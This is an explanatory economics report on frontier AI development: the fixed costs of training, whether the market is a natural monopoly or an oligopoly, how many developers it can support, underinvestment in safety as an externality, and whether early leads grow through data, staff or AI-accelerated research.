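# Increasing returns, market concentration and safety incentives in frontier AI

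## What are increasing returns, and why do they matter for trade and safety?

An industry has increasing returns when a producer gets lower unit costs, or a better product, because it is larger than its rivals or started earlier. Railways, water pipes and electricity grids are the usual examples. Building the network is expensive but extending it to one more household costs very little, so a company that already has a network can undercut a rival that would have to build its own. Such industries tend to have few firms. Governments have regulated these firms, owned them and, where the customers were abroad, tried to make sure that the profitable firm was a domestic one. Developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models has a similar cost structure, and the models may also endanger people who neither make nor buy them.

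### Frontier models and what goes into them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). A fixed threshold tracks the frontier less closely as computing gets cheaper, so relative capability is the better test for economic purposes.

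Training produces the model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers then refine the model on narrower data and reward the outputs they want, which takes less computing and more human labour. Inference is the use of the finished model. Every question from a user requires a new calculation, which occupies chips and uses electricity. Each calculation costs little compared with training, but more than it used to, because many newer systems work through long chains of intermediate steps before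 they answer.

The main inputs are computing power ("compute"), data and talent. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, known as scaling laws, between training compute and model performance, which make very large investments less risky. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that leading laboratories had increased the compute in their frontier models about fourfold every year for fifteen years, while spending on it roughly tripled each year. High-quality public text for training is running short, which makes private collections and model-generated synthetic data more valuable. Talent is scarce because expertise takes years to acquire. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them. Good engineers also find ways to train with less compute, so talent can partly substitute for it.

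### Fixed cost, scale and scope

A fixed cost is what a firm must spend before its first sale, and marginal cost is what one more unit of output costs. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of an AI model into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost each time somebody adapts the model to a new field, and a low marginal cost for running it (inference). They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In November 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which they consider close to the cost of inference.

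If a firm spends F in advance and c on each unit, the average cost of q units is F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows. This is an economy of scale. An outlay of $130 million adds $1 to the cost of every 100,000 tokens if it is spread over 13 trillion tokens, but only ten cents if it is spread over 130 trillion. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because a frontier model goes out of date quickly and its successor needs a new outlay. By early 2026, a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

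Economies of scope exist where one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A single pre-trained model can correct prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in code, and its owner pays for the pre-training once. Network effects arise on the buyer's side. A telephone, for example, is worth more to each subscriber as others join. These effects seem weak for AI models themselves, since one person's chatbot becomes only slightly more useful when a neighbour signs up. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), places them mainly in the applications that other firms build on the models.

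Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what it takes to keep capital and labour in an industry. If investors would stay for a return of 10 per cent and they earn 25, the other 15 points are rent. Rent usually attracts new firms, whose competition removes it, but it can last where a new firm must first sink a huge fixed cost. Lasting rent is much of the reason governments want such industries. The OECD brief notes that countries with weak AI industries can still gain productivity by using the technology, but would capture only a limited share of the rents from developing it.

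### Natural monopoly and its neighbours

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can make the whole of the output that buyers want more cheaply than two or more firms can. The formal condition is that cost is subadditive. Writing C(q) for the cost of producing q units, it requires

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of splitting that total between two firms. Take a fixed cost of $1 billion, a marginal cost of $2 and a total output of 800 million units. One firm spends $1 billion plus $1.6 billion, or $3.25 a unit. Two firms with 400 million units each spend $1.8 billion apiece, $3.6 billion together, or $4.50 a unit. The difference is exactly the second fixed cost, and it is the same however the two firms divide the output.

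Falling average cost is enough to make cost subadditive, but it is not necessary. Suppose that the firm runs short of chips after 800 million units and each further unit costs it $5. Its average cost then rises from $3.25 at 800 million units to $3.60 at a billion, but two firms would still spend $4 billion to produce the billion units that one firm produces for $3.6 billion. Two firms become cheaper only beyond about 1.13 billion units. Whether a market is a natural monopoly therefore depends on how much buyers want as well as on the technology, and a market can stop being one as demand grows.

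Subadditivity is a property of production costs and does not guarantee that a market will have only one firm. In a natural oligopoly, costs and demand leave room for only a few firms, even when anyone may enter. The number also depends on how hard the firms compete, because prices have to cover fixed costs. In a winner-take-most market, a small lead in quality or timing brings a disproportionate share of the profit. This can happen even when fixed costs are modest, for instance when buyers can easily compare products and see no reason to choose the second best.

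A high market share is weaker evidence than any of these, since it describes sales at one date and may only reflect an early start. In 2023 OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI itself and by Microsoft, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier and more intense competition behind it. When they revised the paper fourteen months later, sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The cost argument still held, since training had if anything become more expensive, but OpenAI's lead and market share had been poor guides to how many firms could enter.

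### Competition in quantities and in prices

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot proposed a model in which rival firms each choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers will take the total. Suppose that buyers take Q hundred million units at a price of 14 − Q dollars, and that costs are the same as in the first example above. A monopolist would sell 600 million units at $8. Two Cournot rivals would each sell 400 million units at $6 and make $600 million after paying their fixed costs. This is an equilibrium, because neither firm can do better by changing only its own output. If one firm could commit itself to producing 500 million units, the other's best reply would be to cut back to 350 million. The best-known argument for export subsidies relies on this cutback.

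Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms set prices rather than quantities. If the two products are identical and each firm can serve everyone, a seller at $6 loses the whole market to a rival at $5.99, and the undercutting stops only at the marginal cost of $2. Each firm then loses its entire $1 billion fixed cost, so a second firm that foresees this stays out. Price competition is weaker when products differ, because a slightly more expensive seller keeps some of its customers. Even then, when one firm cuts its price, its rival usually cuts too, whereas a rival in Cournot's model responds to a firm's higher output by reducing its own.

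It is unclear whether Bertrand's or Cournot's model better describes frontier AI. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought competition was close to Bertrand's, because many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs, and users were expected to prefer the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55 per cent of the time. They also warned that below-cost pricing is hard to identify in a young industry with high fixed costs. But developers have to secure chips and data centres well before they sell anything, and firms that build capacity before setting prices can end up at Cournot's outcome.

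### Scale economies in trade theory

Until the late 1970s, the standard theories explained trade by differences between countries. David Ricardo's theory relied on differences in productivity, and Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin's on differences in supplies of land, labour and capital. Both assumed constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so size brings no advantage. Yet most trade was between similar countries, often in similar goods. Paul Krugman and others, drawing on work by Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that increasing returns could explain this. If every model of car has a fixed cost, two identical countries gain when each makes some of the models for both markets, because production runs get longer and average cost falls. Which country makes which product may depend on who happened to start first. This work became known as new trade theory.

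Scale economies also let trade theory cover markets with few firms and the rents those firms can earn, both of which the assumption of constant returns had excluded. In a series of papers from 1981 to 1985, James Brander and Barbara Spencer examined when a government could shift such rents from a foreign firm to a domestic one. The study of policy towards firms in international oligopolies came to be called strategic trade theory. "Strategic" is used in the game-theory sense, meaning that each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Passenger aircraft are strategic in this sense because very few companies make them, while a metal that armies need is not if thousands of small mines sell it at a going price. Officials who speak of the strategic importance of a domestic chip supply usually mean national security or economic resilience, which is a separate argument for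 public money.

### Who pays for safety, and who benefits

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff time or delay that a developer uses to make a model less likely to cause harm. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, training a model to refuse certain requests, and holding back a release until the tests are done. The developer bears the cost, but the benefit is spread more widely, because a failure may injure people with no connection to the company. This benefit to others is an externality, an effect of one party's decision on others that isn't reflected in the prices that party faces. Suppose that a delay costs a developer $100 million and lowers expected harm by $300 million, of which $60 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considers only profit will refuse the delay, even though its total benefit is three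 times its cost. A hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others.

A developer may not capture the full benefit of its safety spending even when everyone affected is a paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete on quantity (Cournot competition). A safer model saves the agencies money, for example when it stops giving travellers unqualified legal advice. The supplier recovers only some of that saving through the fee, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for society. Tsoy considered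 only lower-impact errors like this one. The victims of a catastrophe may have no contract with the developer, in which case it could not recover any of the benefit of protecting them through a fee.

Knowledge also spreads between developers. A method for detecting deception in one developer's model may work in a competitor's, even if the competitor didn't pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 study of frontier AI, treats safety research as having large spillovers and high upfront costs, which makes it close to a public good, one that many can use at once without paying. Safety research therefore has increasing returns too. A large developer can spread the cost of one discovery over more users, and society gains most when every developer adopts it.

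Having fewer developers might therefore make frontier AI safer, since each would bear more of the consequences and feel less pressure to hurry. Vipra and Korinek raised that possibility in 2023, along with the opposite danger that a flaw in one dominant model would spread through the whole economy. Whether fewer developers would be safer depends first on how many firms can recover the fixed cost of a frontier model. If only a few can, it depends on whether they earn rents large enough for a government to gain by backing one of them. If governments do back their own developers, it also depends on whether the money pays for more care or more speed.

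## How many frontier developers can one market support?

A developer can stay in business only if its sales, after the cost of serving users, cover the fixed cost it paid beforehand. How many developers can manage this depends on total spending by buyers, the size of the fixed cost and how hard the developers compete. AI developers choose how much to spend on a model and can spend more to get ahead, whereas economists usually start by assuming that technology sets the fixed cost and that every entrant pays the same amount. Letting developers choose their spending changes how many the market can support, and especially whether a growing market makes room for more.

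### When technology sets the fixed cost

Suppose that buyers spend a total of S dollars on an industry's product whatever its price, and that N identical firms compete in quantities, as in Cournot's model. If each has a marginal cost of c, the price settles at cN/(N − 1), which leaves a margin of 1/N on every dollar of sales. Each firm sells S/N dollars' worth and keeps 1/N of that, so before fixed cost it earns

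S/N × 1/N = S/N²

Doubling the number of firms cuts each one's earnings to a quarter, because each sells half as much at half the margin. New firms enter while S/N² is greater than the fixed cost F, and entry stops when the two are equal:

N = √(S/F)

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) takes this formula from John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). With industry sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $1 billion per firm, the market supports ten firms. If the fixed cost is $10 billion, the formula gives 3.2, so the market supports three. Each of the three earns $11.1 billion before fixed cost, whereas four would earn $6.25 billion each and lose money.

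A growing market therefore supports more firms, but sales have to quadruple for the number of firms to double. Ten firms with fixed costs of $1 billion each spend $10 billion on work that a single firm could do for $1 billion. But buyers then pay only 11 per cent more than marginal cost, compared with 50 per cent more when there are three firms.

The formula depends on Cournot competition between identical products. Under Bertrand's assumptions, a second firm would stay out no matter how large the market was. If products differ enough for each firm to keep some loyal customers, the market can support more firms than the formula gives.

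### When developers choose the fixed cost

A firm that builds a ping-pong ball factory has little choice about what the factory costs, but it can always spend more on research or advertising to try to draw customers from its rivals. Sutton called spending of this second kind an endogenous sunk cost, because the firm cannot recover it and competition between firms determines its size.

In his model, buyers choose the product with the highest ratio of quality to price. Let reaching quality u cost u^γ (u to the power γ), so that a 1 per cent improvement raises the cost by about γ per cent. If one firm offers quality v while its N − 1 rivals offer u, its earnings before fixed cost are

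S × [1 − 1/(1/(N − 1) + v/u)]²

which comes to S/N² when v equals u. Take three firms in a $100 billion market, each earning $11.1 billion and each already spending all of it on quality. A firm that makes its product 10 per cent better would earn $14.1 billion. If γ is 2, the improvement costs it another $2.3 billion, so it goes ahead. Its rivals have the same incentive, and spending climbs until three firms can no longer cover it. If γ is 10, the same improvement costs an extra $17.7 billion and no firm attempts it. In that case firms would settle for lower quality, spend less and leave room for others to enter.

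The number of firms follows from two conditions. A firm stops improving its product when the last dollar spent on quality brings in just one dollar, which happens when 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γF. Entry stops when F = S/N². Putting the second expression into the first gives

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

Market size cancels out of the equation. Doubling the market doubles the value of being better than one's rivals, so firms spend twice as much on quality and an entrant has to match that spending. Solving the equation for several values of γ gives the following results.

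| γ | Cost of doubling quality | Number of firms | One firm's outlay as a share of industry sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 32 times as much | 4.3 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 6.9 | 2.1% |
| 20 | about a million times as much | 11.9 | 0.7% |

The number of firms must be a whole number, and this rounding matters when there are few firms. When γ is 2, the market can support two firms but not three. In a $100 billion market, each firm would earn $25 billion, spend half of it on quality and keep the other $12.5 billion as rent, without attracting a third firm.

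The escalation begins only once a market is fairly large. In a smaller market, firms offer basic quality and the free-entry formula applies. Ford and Stern simulated the change with γ at 2. Under their assumptions, the number of firms rises to about 3.2 as the market grows, then declines slowly towards 2.6. After the turning point, prices rise but quality rises faster, so buyers still get more and more for their money. A small number of firms is therefore weak evidence that customers are worse off. However, Ford and Stern counted only customers' welfare, not the harm the product might do to others.

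None of these numbers is a forecast, since they change with the assumed form of competition. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews the more modest "bounds approach", which looks for a minimum level of concentration that should hold across many forms of competition. Supermarkets seem to have such a minimum, since even large local markets support only a few high-quality chains.

Applying the model to AI is also only illustrative. If quality rises as computing power to the power α, then γ is 1/α, so steeply diminishing returns to computing mean a high γ and more firms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, observe that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If it takes 100 times more, γ would be about 6.6 and the market could support five developers. If it takes 1,000 times more, γ would be about 10 and the market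 could support nearly seven.

But quality in Sutton's model is whatever buyers will pay for, and that can rise much faster than a test score. A company may get little from a program that makes a mistake on one invoice in ten, because an employee still has to check them all. It may pay many times more for a program that makes a mistake on one in a thousand. If small technical gains are worth that much to buyers, γ is low even though the returns to computing diminish steeply, and the market can support only two or three developers.

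### What it costs to stay at the frontier

The best-known figures for frontier models understate their fixed cost because they cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out experimental runs, abandoned approaches and staff salaries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and spending in AI, separates final runs from other development in its estimates for OpenAI. It reports that the company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computing than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in its total development.

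Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares those costs with estimates of the computing behind each company's released models. It allows a lag of one quarter because developers pay for most of the work some months before a release. Final runs took about 12 per cent of MiniMax's R&D computing, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent, which Epoch AI says is close to OpenAI's proportion. That figure leaves out MiniMax's video models, one of which, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 per cent of the company's final-run computing in 2025. At 12 per cent, a final run costing $1 billion implies R&D computing of about $8 billion.

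Staff costs are harder to estimate. Based on press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI put the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The other $5.6 billion included salaries, but there was no separate figure for them. Since researchers' pay is part of the cost of developing a model, $4.1 billion is best read as a minimum for Anthropic's fixed cost that year.

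Inference has become a large expense. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing for R&D and half to serve users in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger share in 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI's inference computing cost $4 billion in the last five months of 2025.

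Some of this spending is less variable than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in order to sell shares to the American public, and put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Inference is a marginal cost when a developer rents chips as customers arrive, but much of it becomes a fixed cost when the developer has promised to pay for the chips whether or not anybody uses them. The developer then has a strong reason to cut prices before it lets the chips stand idle.

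A new developer would not, however, have to match the largest investments in the industry. The five biggest American technology companies made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025 and may make $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD, but much of this buys data centres whose capacity others can rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. An entrant with enough money could rent some of the capacity it needed, although it would have to outbid the existing users.

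### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that machine learning systems could be natural monopolies. The average computing cost of a query falls as queries accumulate, so he concluded that such systems "seem computationally subadditive", meaning that one firm can supply them at lower cost than two. He also conceded that software's fixed costs are small compared with those of a power plant and an electricity grid, so competition between software firms wastes less than competition between utilities would. Goldstein and Salib quote this concession against him.

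That concession looks less plausible now at the frontier, where annual R&D costs run to billions of dollars. Suppose one developer spends $9 billion on R&D and another $9 billion on serving the whole market. If a second developer repeated all the research and took half the customers, the total cost would rise from $18 billion to $27 billion, so on cost alone the case for natural monopoly is strong.

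Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed and low marginal costs are not enough to create a natural monopoly, because once a factory is running at capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This argument is weaker for AI. A developer that runs short of capacity can copy its trained model to another data centre without training it again, whereas a new competitor needs a model of its own. For the argument to hold, larger developers would have to face some further disadvantage, such as having to pay ever higher prices for chips.

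Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about how long the waste lasts. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a second line a few years later for very little. At that rate, repeating a $1 billion training run would cost about $125 million after two years. The second run would still be duplication, so the market remains a natural monopoly in the strict sense, but the amount wasted soon becomes too small to matter much. This applies only to reaching a capability that already exists. Developers who want to stay at the frontier still have to pay to develop new capabilities.

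*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a RAND Corporation report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), lists five criteria for a natural monopoly: similar products, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. It applies these criteria to general-purpose models that have not yet been adapted to a particular use. It classes data, R&D and computing for training as fixed costs, and computing for inference as the variable cost, which it treats as less significant.

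On current evidence, the criteria give mixed results. Economies of scale and scope are large, and a developer cannot recover what it spent on an outdated model. Network effects remain weak. Products are less alike than water or electricity, since developers specialise in particular tasks and some make small models that run on a laptop or phone. A single supplier might therefore be cheaper but serve many buyers worse. Inference is no longer a minor cost for OpenAI, which uses about as much computing power to serve its users as it does for research. Having one developer would still save money, but the saving would be a smaller share of total costs.

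### Will costs outrun the market?

Korinek and Vipra argue that because each generation of models needs a larger investment, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, which creates "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They suspect that this realisation contributed to three deals resembling takeovers in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired away the leaders of the smaller developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. But better models also attract more spending, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether that spending or the required investment will grow faster. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they write only that economies of scale and scope "may" lead to natural monopolies.

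In the free-entry formula, the number of developers depends on the ratio of sales (S) to spending on training (F). If spending on training continues to triple every year, as it had for fifteen years when they wrote, sales must also triple to keep the number of developers constant. If sales only double, the number falls by about 18 per cent a year, and a market with ten developers has three after six years.

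Korinek and Vipra also extend the trend to a model that costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. They cite projections that AI may underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world economy within ten years, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion at its present size. Even if developers collected all of that as revenue, which they would not, the formula would leave room for about three developers. Korinek and Vipra say that training costs cannot outgrow the whole economy for long. Recent growth already looks slower than the old trend. OpenAI's R&D computing less than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

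Goldstein and Salib think the fixed cost is modest relative to demand. They take a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, add about $5 billion for a year of inference, and compare the total with OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They conclude that an upfront cost of that size would not keep anybody out. They are right to compare cost with demand, since that ratio determines the number of firms in the free-entry formula. But both cost figures are too low. The $1 billion covers only a final training run, while OpenAI's R&D computing cost about nine times as much. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost $4 billion in only five months.

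The correction makes a large difference. OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of roughly $17.5 billion in 2025. If that were the whole market, a fixed cost of $1 billion would leave room for four developers, Anthropic's fixed cost of $4.1 billion for two, and OpenAI's $9 billion for only one. These counts are too low because they leave out the sales of Google, xAI and the Chinese developers. But five developers that each spent $9 billion a year would need industry sales of $225 billion, about 13 times the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic.

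In the free-entry equilibrium with N firms, each firm's fixed cost is 1/N of its own sales, so it is at most half when there are two or more firms. OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was equal to about 69 per cent of its sales in 2025, and Anthropic's training costs to about 91 per cent, before salaries. No market with several developers could settle at those levels. The companies were spending in expectation of a much larger market. Goldstein and Salib likewise attribute current losses to investment in research and growth, not to earlier models that failed to recover their costs. Sales have grown quickly since (by March 2026 OpenAI's were running at $25 billion a year), but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier cannot stop investing and collect the return on its last model.

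If developers choose their spending to outdo one another, as in Sutton's model, that spending will follow the size of the market, so asking whether costs or sales will grow faster is partly the wrong question. A boom in sales would bring bigger training runs but little change in the number of developers, and a slump would make every developer spend less. With γ at 10, R&D would settle at about 15 per cent of each developer's sales, so OpenAI would need sales of about $62 billion to support the $9 billion it spent on computing in 2025. Korinek and Vipra instead treat the required investment as set by technology, while Goldstein and Salib treat it as small relative to demand.

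Cheaper training also affects the two models differently. With a fixed entry cost, halving F raises the number of firms by about 41 per cent. In Sutton's model, an improvement that halves the cost of every level of quality leaves γ unchanged, so developers use the saving to build better models and the number at the frontier stays the same. The benefit goes to companies willing to stay slightly behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones. Goldstein and Salib include these followers when they argue that the market is competitive. Including them is reasonable for a customer who can wait four months, but it is little help in estimating how many companies can afford to develop the most capable models.

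### How many developers there are now

The number of developers depends heavily on the definition. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number whose models offer the highest performance available at their price grew from two to eight in three years, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months. The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic". Eight overstates the number of frontier developers, because a cheap model can offer the best performance at its price without being among the most capable. Goldstein and Salib place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the leading edge, with xAI as a possible fourth.

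The free-entry formula gives about three or four developers for a $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $10 billion. Sutton's model also fits that number if γ is somewhere between 2 and 5, so the present count cannot show which model is right. Changes in the market as sales grow would be more informative. If developers' spending rises in proportion to sales and their number hardly changes, that would support Sutton's model.

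The market may not be able to sustain the present number of developers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses. Each entrant hoped to be among the survivors. When the losses became too large, most left, and one or a few companies began to earn monopoly profits. On this view, a crowded market can be an early stage of a concentrated one, and the OECD's count of 47 developers is better evidence of what investors expect than of how many companies will recover their costs.

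Some developers, however, do not need to recover their costs from selling models. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns money from advertising, and Google can use its models to protect its search and office software businesses. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. An owner with other income, or other reasons for wanting a frontier model, can fund a developer even when its share of the market would not pay for the research. The free-entry formula therefore gives a limit only for developers that must cover their costs from model revenue.

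## Does an early lead in AI grow or shrink?

Even if the market has room for only three or four frontier developers, those companies could change from year to year. A developer that gets ahead may attract more users, researchers and money, and can use them to extend its lead. But a developer that is behind can copy what already works, which is usually cheaper than discovering it.

### How small events can decide a market

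In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out why an early lead might grow. In his best-known model, published in 1989, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and chance decides who comes next. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose buyers value their favourite at 10 and the other at 7, and every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. People who prefer B will still choose it while A is no more than 30 adopters ahead, since 30 × 0.1 = 3. Once A is 31 ahead, they choose A too, and from then on its lead can only grow, which Arthur called lock-in.

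Until that happens, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. The count eventually reaches 31 in one direction or the other (after 961 buyers on average), so one technology is certain to win, but nobody can know beforehand which. The winner may also serve buyers worse in the long run than the loser would have. One of Arthur's examples was the light-water nuclear reactor, which the US Navy chose for submarines in the 1950s. It went on to dominate civilian nuclear power, although some engineers thought other designs were better.

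Lock-in takes much longer when buyers add little to one another's benefit. If each adds 0.001 instead of 0.1, A needs a lead of more than 3,000 buyers, which takes about nine million buyers on average. If a new version of B worth one point more came out before then, the threshold would rise to 4,000. Arthur's basic model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies. An owner can cut prices for early buyers or pay to improve a losing product, and Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that this should make lasting lock-in to an inferior product rare.

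Network effects between users of AI models are weak, so Arthur's model, applied directly, predicts little lock-in. If a lead does reinforce itself, it probably does so through data, staff or the research process.

### User data

Goldstein and Salib recount that several antitrust scholars expect user data to make an early lead grow. People's questions and corrections show a developer where its model fails. The developer of a popular model therefore gets more training data, so the model improves faster and becomes more popular still, until no competitor can catch up.

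Joshua Gans, a University of Toronto economist who surveyed the subject in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), showed why the laggard may benefit more than the leader from extra data. Extra data help a good model less than a poor one, so if the returns fall quickly enough, the laggard gains more even though it collects less.

Suppose that a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples it is trained on. A leader with 100 million examples makes mistakes on 10 per cent of tasks, and a laggard with 25 million makes mistakes on 20 per cent. The leader has four times as many users, so it collects another 40 million examples while the laggard collects 10 million. The leader's error rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, to 8.5 per cent, and the laggard's falls by 3.1 points, to 16.9 per cent. For small additions of data, the laggard improves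 more as long as the leader collects less than eight times as much new data as the laggard does.

But diminishing returns help a laggard only while it keeps some users. The leader still makes half as many mistakes, and if that is enough to win every user, the laggard collects no more data and stays at 20 per cent.

Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that user data have become less central. Until late 2024, developers made progress mostly by training on more and more human-produced text. Now the most important method is reinforcement learning in constructed environments. For example, a model tries to repair a piece of software, automatic tests check the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Engineers have to build these environments, but they don't need millions of users.

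This seems right for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is less convincing for work that only the customer can judge. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that frontier developers have no lasting advantage from large-scale pre-training, but he makes a partial exception for data that a company gathers while working with particular customers. A large stock of good environments could also become an advantage if its owner keeps it secret.

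### Researchers who leave

A leader's computing power helps it hire researchers, but researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. California law makes this easier by voiding most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

Korinek and Vipra give several examples in their history. Researchers at Google Brain developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, yet the rapid rise of those models caught Google by surprise. Former OpenAI employees who disliked the company's increasingly commercial direction founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. In November 2024, Anthropic and xAI were two of OpenAI's three closest competitors, along with Google DeepMind.

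A researcher can explain a training method to a new employer, but can't bring the chips or an unreleased model that did part of the research. If AI takes over more of the research, departing staff will probably take a smaller part of a leading developer's advantage with them.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. A better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one, but this feedback does not by itself increase the number of months by which a company leads.

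Let A stand for a developer's capability, and suppose that its speed of progress depends only on the capability it has already reached:

dA/dt = g(A)

Two developers with the same g take equally long to get from any one level to the next, however much AI helps them. A follower that started six months later therefore reaches every level six months later. But the gap in capability can widen. Suppose g(A) = A²/24, with time in months, so that progress accelerates as models improve. If the leader starts from a capability of 1 at month 0 and the follower starts from the same capability at month 6, they develop as follows.

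| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 6 months |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 18 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| 21 | 8.00 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 6 months |
| 22.5 | 16.00 | 3.20 | 5.0 | 6 months |

The formula gives infinite capability at month 24, so it can't describe any real process for long. But it shows how a lead can become more valuable without getting longer. If customers pay according to how much better the best model is, a six-month lead is worth far more at month 22 than at month 6.

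The lag itself grows if the leader also has more resources. Suppose the follower works at 80 per cent of the leader's speed at any given capability. The leader takes 12 months to get from capability 1 to 2 and the follower takes 15, so a six-month lag grows to nine months. The next doubling takes them 6 and 7.5 months, so the lag grows to 10.5 months.

Access to tools matters at least as much. If the follower can use the leader's newest model in its own research, both progress at the speed the leader's model allows. In the example above, the capability gap then stays at 0.33, and by month 18 the follower is only about half a month behind. The follower loses this help if the leader keeps its best model to itself. Most developers sell their models after some delay, so the real situation lies between these two cases.

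Both conditions for a growing lag seem to hold to some extent. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and notes that revenue pays for more computing. A developer with less revenue can still raise money from investors or a parent company, so the advantage of higher revenue is uncertain.

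The forecaster Peter Wildeford says that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones and run them with far more computing than customers can (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Public models are also getting better at AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), so followers get part of the benefit of these tools, but later.

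### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

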